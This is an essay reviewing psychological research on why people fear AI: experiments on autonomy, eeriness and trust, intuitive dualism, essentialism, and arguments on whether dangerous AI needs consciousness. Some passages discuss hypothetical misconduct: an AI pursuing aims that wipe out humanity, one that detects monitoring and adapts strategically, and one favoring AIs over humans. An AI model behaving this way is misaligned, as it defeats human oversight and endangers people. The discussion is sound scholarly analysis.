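Autonomy raised worry about as much as it did in the Corion experiments. Conflicting interests had about the same effect on average, but twice the effect of autonomy in the last experiment. In that experiment, conflicting interests affected conspiracy beliefs much more in China than in the United States, while the effect of autonomy did not differ reliably between the countries.

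People did not judge a system's autonomy and its interests entirely separately. In the first ShopWise experiment, participants who read that the system served its developers thought it more autonomous, although the text gave them no reason to. Those who read that it needed no instructions thought its interests were slightly further from their own. Some people seem to suspect that a system that acts on its own does not act in their interests. The second effect appeared again among Americans in the last experiment, but not among Chinese participants.

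A more serious difficulty is that the descriptions of autonomy also raised privacy questions, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. The autonomous ChatBanker gives personalized answers without any information from the user, so a reader may wonder where it got the information. Distrust of data collection could then produce much of the effect, even in readers who don't think ChatBanker has goals.

The outcome measure is also ambiguous. Half of the conspiracy statements in the survey accused people and half accused AI, and the two halves correlated at 0.78. The people who suspected governments were largely the same ones who suspected machines, even though someone can suspect a government of spying through a shopping app without seeing a mind in the app. The researchers wrote these statements themselves and recommend further testing of the scale. Lin, Brailovskaia and colleagues (2025) developed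 a separate scale in *Dark future*.

### Unease at machine minds

Some researchers measure how creepy a machine seems rather than how dangerous. The "uncanny valley of mind" is the idea that people grow uneasy when a machine's mental abilities come too close to a human's. *Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities* (Grundke, Appel and Stein, 2024) tested this idea with a fictional robot named Ellix. Some participants read that Ellix could think and feel, and others read that it was a tool that followed its programming. They then rated from 1 to 7 how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out the robot made them feel.

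Readers in both experiments found the Ellix with a mind eerier than the tool. In a German-speaking sample of 391 people, its average eeriness rating was 3.38, compared with 1.91 for the tool (d = 0.98). In an American sample of 617, the averages were 3.78 and 2.40 (d = 0.74). These effects are far larger than any effect on perceived harm in the Corion experiments, which fits the suggestion that opinions about one machine change more easily than opinions about AI in general. But the Ellix with a mind still averaged below the scale's midpoint of 4, so the typical reader was only mildly disturbed.

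Since the same robot could think, feel and act independently, the result doesn't show which of these abilities unsettled people. Pauketat and colleagues cite an earlier finding that an AI with both cognitive and emotional capacities scares people more than an AI with only one.

Grundke and colleagues mainly wanted to know who reacts most strongly. They compared people one standard deviation below and above average on several traits by how many points eerier each group found the Ellix with a mind.

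| Trait | Gap when the trait is low (German-speaking sample) | Gap when high | Gap when low (American sample) | Gap when high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative attitudes towards robots | 1.07 | 1.96 | 1.10 | 1.63 |
| Affinity for technology | 2.00 | 0.97 | 1.67 | 1.00 |

People who enjoy getting to know technical systems still found the robot with a mind eerier than the tool, but by much less. The result for negative attitudes partly reflects how they were measured. The measure includes the statement that robots will dominate society, so people who agree with it have reported a fear of robots before reading about Ellix.

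The general tendency to anthropomorphize made no reliable difference in either sample, and religiosity had mixed results. The finding on anthropomorphism is a little surprising, because if seeing minds in nonhuman things makes people uneasy, those who readily see a mind in a car or a tree might be expected to feel more uneasy. But both texts stated plainly whether Ellix had a mind, which left participants little to decide for themselves.

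Unease and perceived threat are also separate judgments. A ventriloquist's dummy can unsettle someone without seeming dangerous. An experiment on eeriness can therefore show that machines that seem to have minds bother people, but not that people expect those machines to harm them.

### Whether danger requires feeling

VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, argues that the popular fear of conscious AI confuses consciousness with intelligence. By consciousness he means felt experience, which overlaps heavily with sentience. He considers only the danger that an AI might wipe out humanity in pursuit of its own aims, not the misuse of AI by people. An AI would need the capability to do this and an objective that leads it to do so, but it could have both without feeling anything.

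VanRullen asks readers to imagine a method that makes an AI conscious and changes nothing else. Using it on a weak system would make that system conscious but no better able to destroy humanity. He also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the reverse case. Suppose an expert reads a program's code and sees that running it will destroy the human race, then learns that running it will also produce a conscious machine. Russell says this "makes absolutely no difference" to her prediction.

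In *Consciousness Is Overrated Anyway (for AI)*, Rieck observes that a boot hurts the person under it whether or not its wearer is conscious. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a system that can tell when people are monitoring it, and adapts its behavior strategically, could pose a risk even if it is completely unconscious. Researchers can test for this ability by watching what the system does, without settling whether it feels anything.

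The argument depends on the premise that intelligence and feeling can vary independently. VanRullen calls this a first approximation and considers two ways in which consciousness might matter indirectly. One is through empathy. An AI that knows what pain is like might be less willing to cause it, and the neuroscientist Michael Graziano has compared computers without consciousness to sociopaths. If he is right, feeling would make a powerful AI safer. But VanRullen notes that consciousness would not guarantee empathy, and many conscious humans are cruel.

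Alternatively, very advanced intelligence may require the same kind of computation that produces consciousness, in which case every AI capable of wiping out humanity would also be conscious. Someone who feared conscious AI would then fear all of these systems, but the danger would still come from their intelligence and aims, not their consciousness.

*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) raises a different objection, based on what an AI might believe about itself. An AI that sees itself as a "utility monster", a being whose pleasures outweigh everyone else's, might conclude that it is morally right to always favor AIs, even if this meant killing all humans. The paper therefore argues that AIs would be safer if they were provably not conscious and knew it. But an unfeeling AI could also mistakenly believe that it is conscious and act on that belief. The example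 doesn't show that feeling itself is dangerous, because the danger comes from the AI's belief and its power.

### How people's fears compare with the argument

If people judged AI as VanRullen does, whether a machine has feelings should make little difference to their fear of it. The crossed Corion experiments mostly fit this prediction, but the second experiment doesn't. This may be because, as VanRullen suspects, people think of conscious beings as free and beyond human control, and of machines as neither. The participants who read about Corion's feelings and concluded that it was autonomous were reasoning this way.

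Some people distinguish autonomy from feeling in their own arguments. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning. Four speakers described a hostile uprising that starts when AI gains advanced autonomous capabilities or escapes human control. In another group of arguments, four speakers said that superintelligent AI need not be conscious or resemble a human mind, and that people who fail to see this leave themselves open to domination. These numbers are far too small to show how common either view is.

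On VanRullen's account, capability and a harmful objective also have to occur together. An autonomous AI that shares its users' goals should therefore frighten them much less than one that acts against them, and autonomy should matter more when interests conflict. Zhao and colleagues tested for this pattern and found no reliable sign of it overall. Autonomy and conflicting interests each raised conspiracy beliefs, and their effects added up. People may be treating them as two separate reasons for suspicion, though detecting an interaction usually takes a larger sample than detecting either effect alone. The texts in these experiments also described a conflict between customers and a company, rather than between humanity and a machine with its own aims.

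Judgments of AI's capability fit the argument least well. In the survey by Zhao and colleagues, people who thought AI was better at solving problems were no more worried about society (r = 0.05) and had no reliably stronger conspiracy beliefs (r = 0.09), though they did see a slightly greater threat to themselves (r = 0.18). These links were weak even though the same people tended to think AI was more autonomous (r = 0.42). Perhaps people see intelligence without independence as a useful tool, and its benefits offset any fear it causes.

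Perceived intelligence seems to matter more for trust than perceived feeling does. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 American adults to rate ChatGPT on 20 mental capacities and to answer questions such as whether Colombia or Germany has more people. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice came from earlier participants and was right about 62% of the time, roughly as often as the people receiving it. When the advice contradicted their answer, participants switched in 58% of cases. Those who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT followed the advice considerably more often, while those who attributed more capacity for experience to it followed the advice slightly less.

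Someone might trust an AI's answer about populations and still fear what it could do with control of a power grid. Colombatto and colleagues also didn't manipulate people's beliefs about ChatGPT, so those who already liked taking its advice may have decided that it must be intelligent.

The experiment gives a reason to be cautious about fear ratings. People who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT said they trusted it more in general (r = 0.25), but in the task they were, if anything, slightly less likely to take its advice (r = −0.10). The Corion, ShopWise and Ellix experiments all rely on what people say about their fear or unease. A seven-point scale can't show whether a participant who calls AI harmful would refuse to let an AI agent manage her bank account.

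## Intuitive dualism and two opposite predictions about AI

The texts about Corion and Ellix stated whether the machine had a mind. Outside an experiment, people have to decide that for themselves. Intuitive dualism, the feeling that minds are separate from matter, may affect what they decide, but it is less clear how. It could reassure people, because they see a machine as only matter, and matter doesn't want anything. Or it could alarm them, because a machine that talks and reasons seems to contain something nobody put there. Psychologists have tests of this intuition that could help decide between the two predictions, although they disagree about what the tests show.

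### The duplicate test

In an experiment by Hood and colleagues (2012), five- and six-year-olds whispered their names to a live hamster and then watched a machine appear to copy it. They were more willing to credit the copy with the hamster's physical features, such as a broken tooth, than with its memories. Forstmann and Burgmer (2015), in *Adults are intuitive mind-body dualists*, adapted the experiment into a written test for adults.

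Participants first imagine a device that scans an object atom by atom and builds a 100% identical copy. They then read six physical facts about a laboratory hamster named Jimmy (for example, he has a scar on his back) and six mental ones (for example, he is afraid of a cruel intern). A second later, a copy of Jimmy called Bert appears. Participants rate from 1 to 7 whether each fact is true of Jimmy and whether it is true of Bert. If minds are entirely physical, a perfect physical copy should have both Jimmy's fear and his scar. Forstmann and Burgmer therefore take it as a sign of dualism when ratings drop more from Jimmy to Bert on the mental facts than on the physical ones.

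In the first of their eight studies, 98 adults rated whether Bert had Jimmy's traits, with averages of 5.77 for physical traits and 3.91 for mental ones (d = 1.09). The mental rating is just below the scale's midpoint, which means "undecided", so the average participant was unsure whether Bert shared Jimmy's mind. Later studies removed the hamsters' names, in case these had made the copy seem like a separate individual, and then replaced the hamster with a human scientist or a robot.

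| What the device copied | Drop from original to copy, physical facts | Drop from original to copy, mental facts |
|---|---|---|
| Hamster with a name | 0.93 | 2.85 |
| Hamster without a name | 1.01 | 2.09 |
| Human scientist | 0.48 | 1.05 |
| Robot | 0.38 | 0.39 |

The robot's "mental" facts described computation, such as its ability to solve a complex math puzzle in under 10 milliseconds. Participants judged that its copy would lose no more of these abilities than of its physical features. Forstmann and Burgmer had expected a small gap or none, because only 23% of people in a pretest said that such a robot had a mind, compared with 95% for the scientist. Participants seem to have regarded the robot's abilities as part of the machine, so a copy of the machine would have them too. But the researchers deliberately avoided describing the robot in humanlike terms, and people answered years before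 they could hold a conversation with a chatbot.

Three studies tested whether people fall back on dualism when they think less carefully. Participants who had to remember the string "n63#m1Q" during the test showed a gap of 1.77 points between Bert's physical and mental traits, compared with 0.90 for those who had to remember "1234567". The gap was also wider among participants who wrote about a time when intuition had led to a good outcome than among those who wrote about careful reasoning (3.46 against 1.99, and 3.39 against 2.50 in a larger repeat). In the last two studies, the device destroyed Jimmy and rebuilt him elsewhere, so there was only ever one hamster. The gap was 0.85 when the device used new molecules and 0.37 when it used his old ones, perhaps because people believe the original matter contains an essence.

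The test has a weakness even if the copy is perfect. One of the mental facts is that Jimmy vividly remembers his sister. A strict materialist could deny that Bert remembers her, because Bert never met her and the word "remember" applies only to things that actually happened to a person. The teleported hamster case is less open to this objection, and the gap there was smaller but didn't disappear.

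People's stated views about mind and body only weakly predicted their answers about the hamster. Forstmann and Burgmer asked 108 students to choose a picture showing how far apart body and mind are, and to rate statements such as "Minds can exist independently of bodies". Answers on the duplicate test correlated at r = 0.17 with the picture choice and 0.22 with the statement ratings. The statements formed an unreliable scale, which would weaken the second correlation, but correcting for that alone raises it only to about 0.34.

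### The afterlife test

The other common test removes the body instead of copying it. Hoogeveen, Altay and colleagues, in *Does She Still Love and Feel Hungry?*, gave it to 10,195 people in 24 countries. Participants read about Bill, whose grandmother falls ill and dies. In half of the cases a doctor tells Bill that she is dead, and in the other half a priest or other religious authority tells him that she is with God. Participants then answer six yes-or-no questions about her. Three concern bodily states, such as whether she can still be hungry, and three concern mental states, such as whether she still loves Bill. The usual measure of dualism is the number of mental states a participant says continue minus the number of bodily ones.

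About 59% said that she still loves Bill and 42% that she still knows what his favorite food is, but only 5% said that she can still be hungry. Overall, people said yes to 47% of the mental questions and 16% of the bodily ones. Yet the most common pattern, given by 39% of participants, was no to all six questions. Zero was the most common number of yes answers in every country surveyed except China, India, Japan, Romania and Singapore.

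Researchers mainly disagree about which of these results matters more. Suppose that six people out of ten say everything stops at death, and the other four say that love continues but hunger doesn't. The gap between love and hunger is 40 percentage points, a large effect by most standards, even though most of the group gave no dualist answer. Barrett and colleagues (2021) compared six populations, including non-Western ones, and stressed that most answers from most participants in every population were not dualist, although participants were somewhat more likely to say that mental traits survive death than bodily ones. They concluded that people's default is "intuitive materialism", the view that the mind stops when the body does.

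Shtulman (2022), in *Religion as a Testing Ground for Cognitive Science*, argues that people have to learn dualism, citing a study in which the Shuar of Ecuador and a Ukrainian group did not reliably separate mental from bodily traits when they thought about the dead. Shtulman adds that young children generally say all of a person's capacities end with death, and that they are as likely to claim that God eats and grows as that he thinks and dreams. Children's idea of God becomes less bodily as they get older, whereas it should become more bodily if they started out thinking of minds and bodies as separate.

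Answering no on the afterlife test is weak evidence against dualism, since someone could believe that the mind is separate from the body but dies with it. Hoogeveen and colleagues themselves call this separation necessary but not sufficient for afterlife beliefs. Also, if dualism is learned, it doesn't seem to come from Western schooling. Chudek and colleagues (2014) found that Fijians with more Western education gave fewer dualist interpretations than other Fijians.

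The psychologist Iris Berent defends a weaker form of intuitive dualism. In the Cognitive Science Society's *How to tell a dualist?*, she compares it to a liking for cheap coffee. Someone who buys an expensive cup may like saving money as much as anyone else, but like good coffee more. Dualism may likewise influence everyone's judgments but sometimes be outweighed by other intuitions, including essentialism. In her evidence, people judged thoughts less likely than sensations and emotions to appear in a replica of someone's body, but not less likely to survive death. This contrast is harder to explain away than either result alone, because doubts about the copying machine would lower the replica ratings without affecting beliefs about the afterlife. However, few results could refute the weaker claim, since a non-dualist answer can always be attributed to a competing intuition.

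It remains disputed whether people are dualists by default or learn to be, and whether a relative gap is enough to call someone a dualist. Researchers don't need to settle the first question to predict beliefs about AI. They need people to differ in how dualist they are, which people plainly do, and a measure that captures the difference, which is harder to get. Hoogeveen and colleagues included the picture of body and mind from the earlier research, and it did not predict the gap between mental and bodily states. Their data were about 14 times as likely if there was no relationship as if there was one. A question such as "Is the mind separate from the body?" in a survey about AI would therefore measure people's stated philosophy and probably miss the intuition.

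### From dualism to reassurance or alarm

The reassuring line of thought is that minds are not physical and machines are entirely physical, so a machine has no mind and can't want anything. It may break down or be misused, but it poses no threat of its own. A retired engineer who thinks this way might worry about criminals using AI to forge his signature but find the idea of a machine uprising childish.

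Some people do seem to think that AI lacks a soul or consciousness. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) suggests that people may doubt AI sentience because they think it requires a soul or an essence that AI lacks, and cites a 2023 survey in which 24% called sentient AI impossible. In interviews reported in *Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025), participants imagined robots indistinguishable from humans and still said the robots would lack things such as consciousness and a soul. Neither source examines whether these beliefs made people less afraid of AI.

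Berent draws the opposite conclusion. Her 2020 Los Angeles Times opinion article, *The real reason we're afraid of robots*, starts from how people explain movement. People are astonished when a ball rolls off by itself but not when a person gets up from the couch and goes to the fridge, because they attribute the ball's movement to physical forces and the person's to beliefs and goals. Deep down, she argues, they feel that thinking is free of the limits on matter. AI violates this division because it is made of silicon and plastic but seems to think. People find this contradiction hard to tolerate, and rather than give up such a basic assumption, they distort the facts by crediting the machine with an immaterial mind and a will. In their imagination it turns "from faithful servant to rebellious menace". She cites the golem of Jewish legend, a clay figure that comes to life and rebels, and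 Frankenstein's monster as signs that the fear is far older than computers.

Her argument explains the fear in two ways that don't quite fit together. In the first, people are afraid because they believe the machine has a will and can therefore disobey. In the second, the mixture of mind and matter is itself frightening, and people mistake their fright for a sign that the machine is hostile. If the first explanation is right, fear should be greatest in people who are sure that AI has a will, whereas if the second is right, it might be greatest in people who are undecided.

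Both versions have gaps. Having a will does not make something hostile, and most of the beings to which people attribute a will, such as their neighbors, don't frighten them much. Nor can a mixture of mind and matter be frightening in general, because an intuitive dualist sees every human being as one. The explanation has to rely on the machine being an artifact that people made and expected to stay inert. The old stories also support it only in part. Zombies are on Berent's list, but Chudek and colleagues class them as bodies without minds, and Pinocchio, a puppet that comes to life, is not very threatening, since he mostly wants to be a real boy.

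The inference from having a mind to having a will has some indirect support. *A free will needs a free mind* (Forstmann and Burgmer, 2018) reports that belief in dualism and belief in physicalism relate differently to belief in free will. But someone who thinks free will needs an immaterial mind could just as well conclude that a computer has neither. Both the reassuring argument and the alarming one assume a link between mind and will.

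### Measurements that would tell them apart

The obvious test, measuring dualism and fear of AI in the same people, would be a weak one. In both arguments, dualism affects fear by changing how much will people see in AI. This mediated effect is a × b, where a is the effect of dualism on perceived will and b is the effect of perceived will on fear. Both arguments take b to be positive, but the sign of a differs between them, because dualism should lower perceived will if it reassures people and raise it if it alarms them.

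Suppose a is either 0.3 or −0.3 and b is 0.3, in units of standard deviations. If there are no other routes between dualism and fear, the correlation between them is only about 0.09, positive or negative. Researchers would need nearly a thousand participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small. They would need only about 85 to detect the link between dualism and perceived will, so it would make sense to test that link first.

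A correlation near zero could also arise because two groups cancel each other out. Berent's argument applies only when a machine seems to think. A dualist who regards a chatbot as advanced autocomplete has no contradiction to resolve, and may stay calm until it says something he finds clever. Researchers could test this by measuring participants' dualism, then showing some of them an AI solving a hard problem and others the same AI failing at it.

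| What researchers would measure | If dualism reassures | If dualism alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Will that stronger dualists see in AI | Less than others see | More than others see |
| Their fear that AI will turn on people | Lower | Higher |
| Their fear that people will misuse AI | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Effect on them of seeing AI reason well | Little extra fear | More extra fear than in others |
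| Duplicate test with an AI that converses | No gap, as with the robot | A gap, as with the hamster |

The row on misuse serves as a check. If stronger dualists were more afraid of everything on the form, including misuse, the likelier explanation would be general anxiety or a habit of agreeing. The last row is harder to interpret because people know that software can be copied, so they might expect a copied chatbot to be identical even if they felt that something about it was immaterial.

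To show that dualism causes the fear, researchers would have to change how dualist people are. The memory and writing tasks in the duplicate studies both did this briefly, but they could also affect fear directly. Someone who has just written in praise of gut feelings may trust a gut feeling about robots, whatever she thinks about minds. Researchers could also compare groups of people. According to Hibbert (2022), in *Research shows idea that mind and body are separate is natural*, Berent and Rachel Theodore found that autistic people are more likely to see mind and body as one. If dualism alarms people, autistic people should on average be less afraid of a machine revolt than others, and if it reassures people, they should be more afraid. But the groups may differ in many other ways, such as how much they use technology, so a difference in fear would only be suggestive.

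### The nearest evidence

No published study appears to have measured intuitive dualism and beliefs about AI risk in the same people. The closest correlational evidence concerns religion. *God or the Machine?* (2026) reports two surveys. One measured anxiety about AI in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, and the other measured how far 411 religious Americans saw AI as a threat. Taken together, the surveys linked higher religiosity to more negative attitudes toward AI.

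Religions commonly teach that people have souls, so this could support Berent, but the American survey suggests other explanations. It tested three possible mediators: moral progressivism, the belief that God created humans in his image, and an aversion to "playing God". It did not test dualism as a mediator. A churchgoer who thinks that engineers should not imitate creation can object to AI without supposing that it has a will or any inner life. According to the study, social identity and moral attitudes toward interfering with nature may explain the link.

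Religiosity is a poor stand-in for dualism because it also covers attending services, praying, belonging to a community and holding certain moral views, any of which could affect what someone thinks of AI. It does go with belief in a separate mind to some extent. In *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025), people who believed more strongly in an immortal soul were more likely to judge that consciousness is not physical. Hoogeveen and colleagues also found a wider gap between mental and bodily states among religious people, about 43 percentage points for the most religious and 17 for the least. Because even the least religious showed a gap, researchers who treated all unbelievers as non-dualists would misclassify some of them.

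Between countries, the relationship disappears or even reverses. In countries where people saw religion as more of a norm, the gap between mental and bodily states tended to be smaller (r = −0.48, across 24 countries). Comparing fear of AI in a devout country and a secular one would therefore provide very little evidence about dualism, and might be misleading. Religious people's stated beliefs are also an imperfect measure of their intuitions, because they partly reflect doctrine. Shtulman describes experiments in which believers said that God is everywhere and knows everything, but misremembered a story as though a landing jet had stopped God from hearing two birds.

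Techno-animism, the belief that machines can have spirits or souls, is closer to what Berent means. Pauketat and colleagues measured it in their research on Corion as a covariate, a background difference between people to account for when estimating the effects of the descriptions. It would still be an imperfect test of her argument. She claims that people credit machines with immaterial minds because machines violate a boundary, but someone who grew up with the idea that rivers, tools and dolls can have spirits may not see that boundary, and might react calmly to the idea of a robot with a soul.

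Two experiments have examined parts of this reasoning. In *Supplemental Materials for "Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will"*, Sytsma and Snater report asking 886 people from over 100 countries to imagine a copy of themselves. Some imagined an android running a perfect computer simulation of their brain, while others imagined a molecule-by-molecule duplicate of their body and were told that any non-physical soul or mind would not be copied. On a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral, people leaned toward agreeing that the android would think (5.05), have goals and ambitions (4.46) and have free will (4.35). Ratings for the physical duplicate did not reliably differ on any of these.

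On average, then, people didn't treat an immaterial part as necessary for having goals, which is a problem for the reassuring argument as an account of the typical person. But responses varied widely, with a typical spread of about two points, and they concerned a copy of a human brain, which is very different from a chatbot. People with a religious affiliation attributed less free will to the android than those without one (4.24 against 4.92, d = 0.31). If affiliation reflects dualism at all, this difference fits the reassuring argument, while the survey evidence on religiosity and anxiety seems to fit the alarming one. Religion is therefore not much use as a proxy for dualism when choosing between the two arguments.

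De Freitas and colleagues came closest to changing the relevant belief in one of their six studies, which presented robots that look and behave exactly like people as capable of consciousness. This made participants more comfortable with the robots, though they remained concerned about what makes humans distinctive. The result suggests that believing a machine has a mind is not enough to make it seem menacing. However, people found the robot Ellix eerier when they had read that it could think and feel. The results may differ because the robots did, since a machine that already passes for human might be more disturbing without a mind. Neither study measured dualism, and people can be comfortable with a robot employee without thinking that AI is safe.

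### What a debunking argument can establish

Berent uses her psychological account to urge readers to "rein in our irrational fears" and attend to dangers she considers real, such as threats to privacy, democracy and the economy. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. Such an argument is meant to show that having a belief is no evidence for it, because the process that produced the belief would have done so whether or not it was true.

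Such an argument can take away one reason for a belief without showing that the belief is false. A man who is afraid of heights would be frightened on any balcony, so his fear is no evidence that this one is unsafe, though it still could be. Berent concedes in her article that nothing she says proves a robot rebellion impossible. In *The "Hard Problem of Consciousness" Arises from Human Psychology* (Berent, 2023), she also says that tracing an intuition to psychology cannot settle what consciousness is, but does weaken arguments that rest on the intuition.

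By that standard, her account of robot fear weakens arguments that move from "it feels as though the machine has a will" to "it will rise against us", but not arguments that don't rely on that feeling. VanRullen's argument, for instance, requires only a capable system with a harmful objective. Someone can reject the idea of the machine as a golem and still accept the whole argument. Whether it is right depends on how AI systems behave, which a study of human intuitions can't settle.

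The same debunking argument applies to people who dismiss the danger. If the retired engineer is calm because he feels that mere matter can't want anything, his calm also comes from dualism, and he would feel it however dangerous the machines were. A critic could use Berent's own words to urge him to rein in his irrational confidence. The argument therefore favors neither side until studies show which people are reasoning from the intuition, and no studies that could show this exist yet. Berent also describes the intuition as part of human nature. If everyone had it to the same degree, it could not explain why some people fear AI and others don't. Her later comparison with coffee leaves more room for differences between people.

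The article's only claim about whether the fear is justified is that doomsday scenarios are "nowhere in sight" because AI lacks common sense. Her examples were Siri listing McDonald's branches when asked for restaurants other than McDonald's, and cars that might not recognize a baby on a highway. She argued that a Tesla that sometimes fails to steer around an unfamiliar object is hardly likely to decide to seize control from its driver.

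That was a fair description of much of the AI of 2020, but it is out of date. Current language models handle the restaurant request easily, and people now give AI agents long tasks to plan and carry out with little supervision. These advances remove the article's main reason for calling the scenario improbable, though they don't show that an AI will turn against people. The claim that the fear is irrational now depends on the psychology alone.

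## Essentialism and the belief that minds belong to humans

People can doubt that machines think without having any feeling about whether minds are physical. A machine may seem like the wrong kind of thing to have a mind. A midwife who hears that a chatbot has passed a medical exam might agree that its answers were good and still insist that it doesn't really know any medicine. Psychological essentialism could explain her reaction. If she believes a mind is part of the hidden inner nature of humans, or of living things, she won't think a computer can get one by passing an exam.

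### The raccoon and the coffeepot

Psychologists test essentialism by changing how a thing looks and asking what it is. In *Concepts, Kinds, and Cognitive Development* (1989), Frank Keil told children about doctors who dyed a raccoon black, gave it a white stripe and put a sac of smelly stuff inside it, so that it looked and smelled like a skunk. The youngest children tended to say it had become a skunk, but older ones said it was still a raccoon. Children of all ages accepted the change when the story was about a coffeepot turned into a bird feeder.

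AI falls between these cases. It is an artifact, like the coffeepot, and people mostly decide what an artifact is by its purpose and what it does. By that standard, a machine that reasons counts as a reasoner. But if having a mind depends on an inner nature, as being a raccoon does, then a machine that talks like a person is still only a machine, just as a raccoon with a stripe painted on it is still a raccoon. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that the psychologist Benoît Monin noticed people responding to each advance in AI by saying that it was not "real intelligence", only mimicry and pattern matching.

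People can doubt that a chatbot feels pain without being essentialists. Language models learn from human writing, so one that outputs "I'm in pain" may only be repeating what people write. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* describes an experiment by Allen and Caviola in which participants could earn more money in a game by harming a chatbot based on GPT-4. Harming it triggered long messages that described suffering and begged them to stop. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the chatbot's capacity to suffer at 9.5 on average before the game and 15.1 afterwards. Most seem to have taken the pleading as pretense, which is a reasonable response to a system that learned to imitate people. To find out whether essentialism is also involved, researchers need a machine that resembles a human on the inside too.

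### A colleague named Emma

Ladak and Caviola (2025) described such a machine in *Digital sentience skepticism*. Participants imagined a video call in the year 2200 with Emma, a new colleague who is warm, friendly and just like a typical human in looks, behavior and emotional expression. They then learned that Emma is an AI and that experts unanimously agree it has genuine feelings. They rated the extent to which Emma, ChatGPT, an ant, a chimpanzee and a human each have real feelings, desires and other mental states. Seventy percent rated the ant higher than Emma.

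Four more versions of the story tested what might change people's minds.

| What participants read about Emma | Average rating compared with the ant's |
|---|---|
| One-hour video call | Lower |
| Regular contact for a year | Lower |
| A digital replica of a human, with all the brain capacities that make people sentient | About the same |
| A robotic body with skin, hair and fluid movements | About the same |
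| A biological body, with a chip holding an exact replica of a human brain | About the same |

The digital replica is the most informative version because it works as a human brain does, rather than merely imitating human behavior. People still rated it no higher than an insect. Another study by Allen and Caviola told participants that a "digital human" had exactly the same capacities for suffering and pleasure as a biological one. Participants attributed only about half as much sentience to it, so many of them in effect rejected this premise.

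Ladak and Caviola also found that 44% of people believed AI can never have feelings, 31% were unsure and 25% thought it possible. Many participants cited AI's lack of biology as a key reason it could not be sentient. This fits essentialism well, but the reasons people give for a judgment aren't always what produced it. Someone who finds a feeling computer silly may mention biology because it sounds like a proper argument. People may also fail to imagine how convincing Emma would be in person, or prefer not to believe in machines that would deserve rights and wages.

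Answers also depend on the wording of the question. In the 2023 survey by Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, only 24% called sentient AI impossible, while 38% were unsure and 38% thought it possible. Another team asked 750 Americans in more abstract terms whether future AI could have subjective experience, and the typical respondent thought it more likely than not by the end of the century. If people had a firm sense that machines are the wrong kind of thing to have a mind, wording should not affect their answers this much. Perhaps the intuition is stronger when they picture a particular machine claiming to be sad.

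These studies asked mainly about feelings. A participant who rated Emma below an ant might still have trusted Emma with the company's accounts.

### Essence in the body, mind outside it

Dualism places a person's identity in the mind, apart from the body, whereas essentialism, as Berent describes it in her article for the Cognitive Science Society, places it in an innate essence hidden inside the body. She thinks the competition between these two views explains why people's ideas about the dead are so mixed.

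In Berent's study of replicas and the afterlife, people judged knowledge that could be inborn more likely to survive death than knowledge that has to be learned. For example, they thought that knowing how living things differ from lifeless ones was more likely to survive than knowing how Paris differs from London. They didn't judge thoughts more likely to survive than sensations. Berent suggests that inborn traits seem closer to a person's core. That is plausible, though it is a little strange that people would think traits belonging to an essence in the body are more likely to outlast the body.

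The same competition between dualism and essentialism could make people inconsistent about AI, though Berent doesn't discuss machines in this article. Dualism allows for a mind without a living body, so a computer could have one. Essentialism ties the mind to a living body and an inborn nature, and a language model has neither, since it gets what it knows from training. Someone arguing with a chatbot may feel that it is being stubborn on purpose, then later dismiss it as a fake.

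The results for Emma fit this account only partly. If people place the essence in the body, a biological body should have raised Emma's rating, but it didn't. They may have placed it in the brain, which was still a chip, or in having been born rather than built. Dualism could also explain the low rating of the digital replica, because people who doubt that a copied hamster keeps its memories may also doubt that a copied brain has a mind. To separate these explanations, researchers could describe a being grown from human cells in a factory, with a living brain but no parents. Essentialists should accept that it has a mind if they care about biology, but not if they care about origins.

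### Whether human minds can grow

Essentialism often includes the idea that a thing's inner nature is fixed. People differ in their implicit theories of the human mind, meaning how far they believe that human mental abilities are fixed or can grow. Dang and Liu (2022), in *Implicit theories of the human mind predict competitive and cooperative responses to AI robots*, found that people who believe human minds can grow respond less competitively to robots. Their *A growth mindset about human minds promotes positive responses to intelligent technology*, from the same year, links this belief to more favorable reactions to intelligent technology.

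This may be because people who think ability is fixed don't expect to improve as machines catch up. A translator who believes she can't get any better may see each new language model as a rival, but if she expects to keep learning, she may see it as something to learn with.

Allan, Vonasch and Bartneck, in *The Doors of Social Robot Perception*, measured a broader version of this belief in 246 American adults, who rated statements such as "People can change even their most basic qualities". Those who saw personal qualities as changeable had less negative attitudes towards robots (r = −0.26, or about 7% of shared variance). The link was about half as strong but still significant after the researchers accounted for gender, education, experience with robots, exposure to science fiction and interest in technology. The belief didn't reliably predict whether people would accept or use a robot,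 so it seems more closely related to unease about robots than to what people plan to do.

Allan and colleagues also found that people who saw qualities as fixed liked robots better when they thought of them as servants. Their average evaluation was 5.74 out of 7 when they saw a robot very much as a servant and 4.96 when they saw it less that way. Among people who saw qualities as changeable, the averages were almost the same, at 5.80 and 5.69. The researchers found this pattern in an exploratory analysis, after their attempt to manipulate the robot's role had partly failed, so it may not hold up. If it does, people who see qualities as fixed may object less to capable machines than to machines that aren't subordinate to humans.

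In *Better than Us* (2022), participants watched a video of a robot defeating human players in a general knowledge quiz. Those who saw personal qualities as fixed felt more threatened, both in practical matters such as jobs and in their identity as humans. This links the belief to perceived threat, but the belief is about people. Someone can think that human ability is fixed and also that machines could have minds, so a questionnaire about personal growth doesn't measure whether people think minds belong to humans.

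### What makes someone human

People who feel that machines are catching up can also change their idea of what it takes to be human. Santoro and Monin (2023) named this the "AI effect". They listed 20 human attributes. AI shares ten of them, such as using logic, using language and recognizing faces, while the other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humor, holding beliefs and feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed the division. Respondents rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

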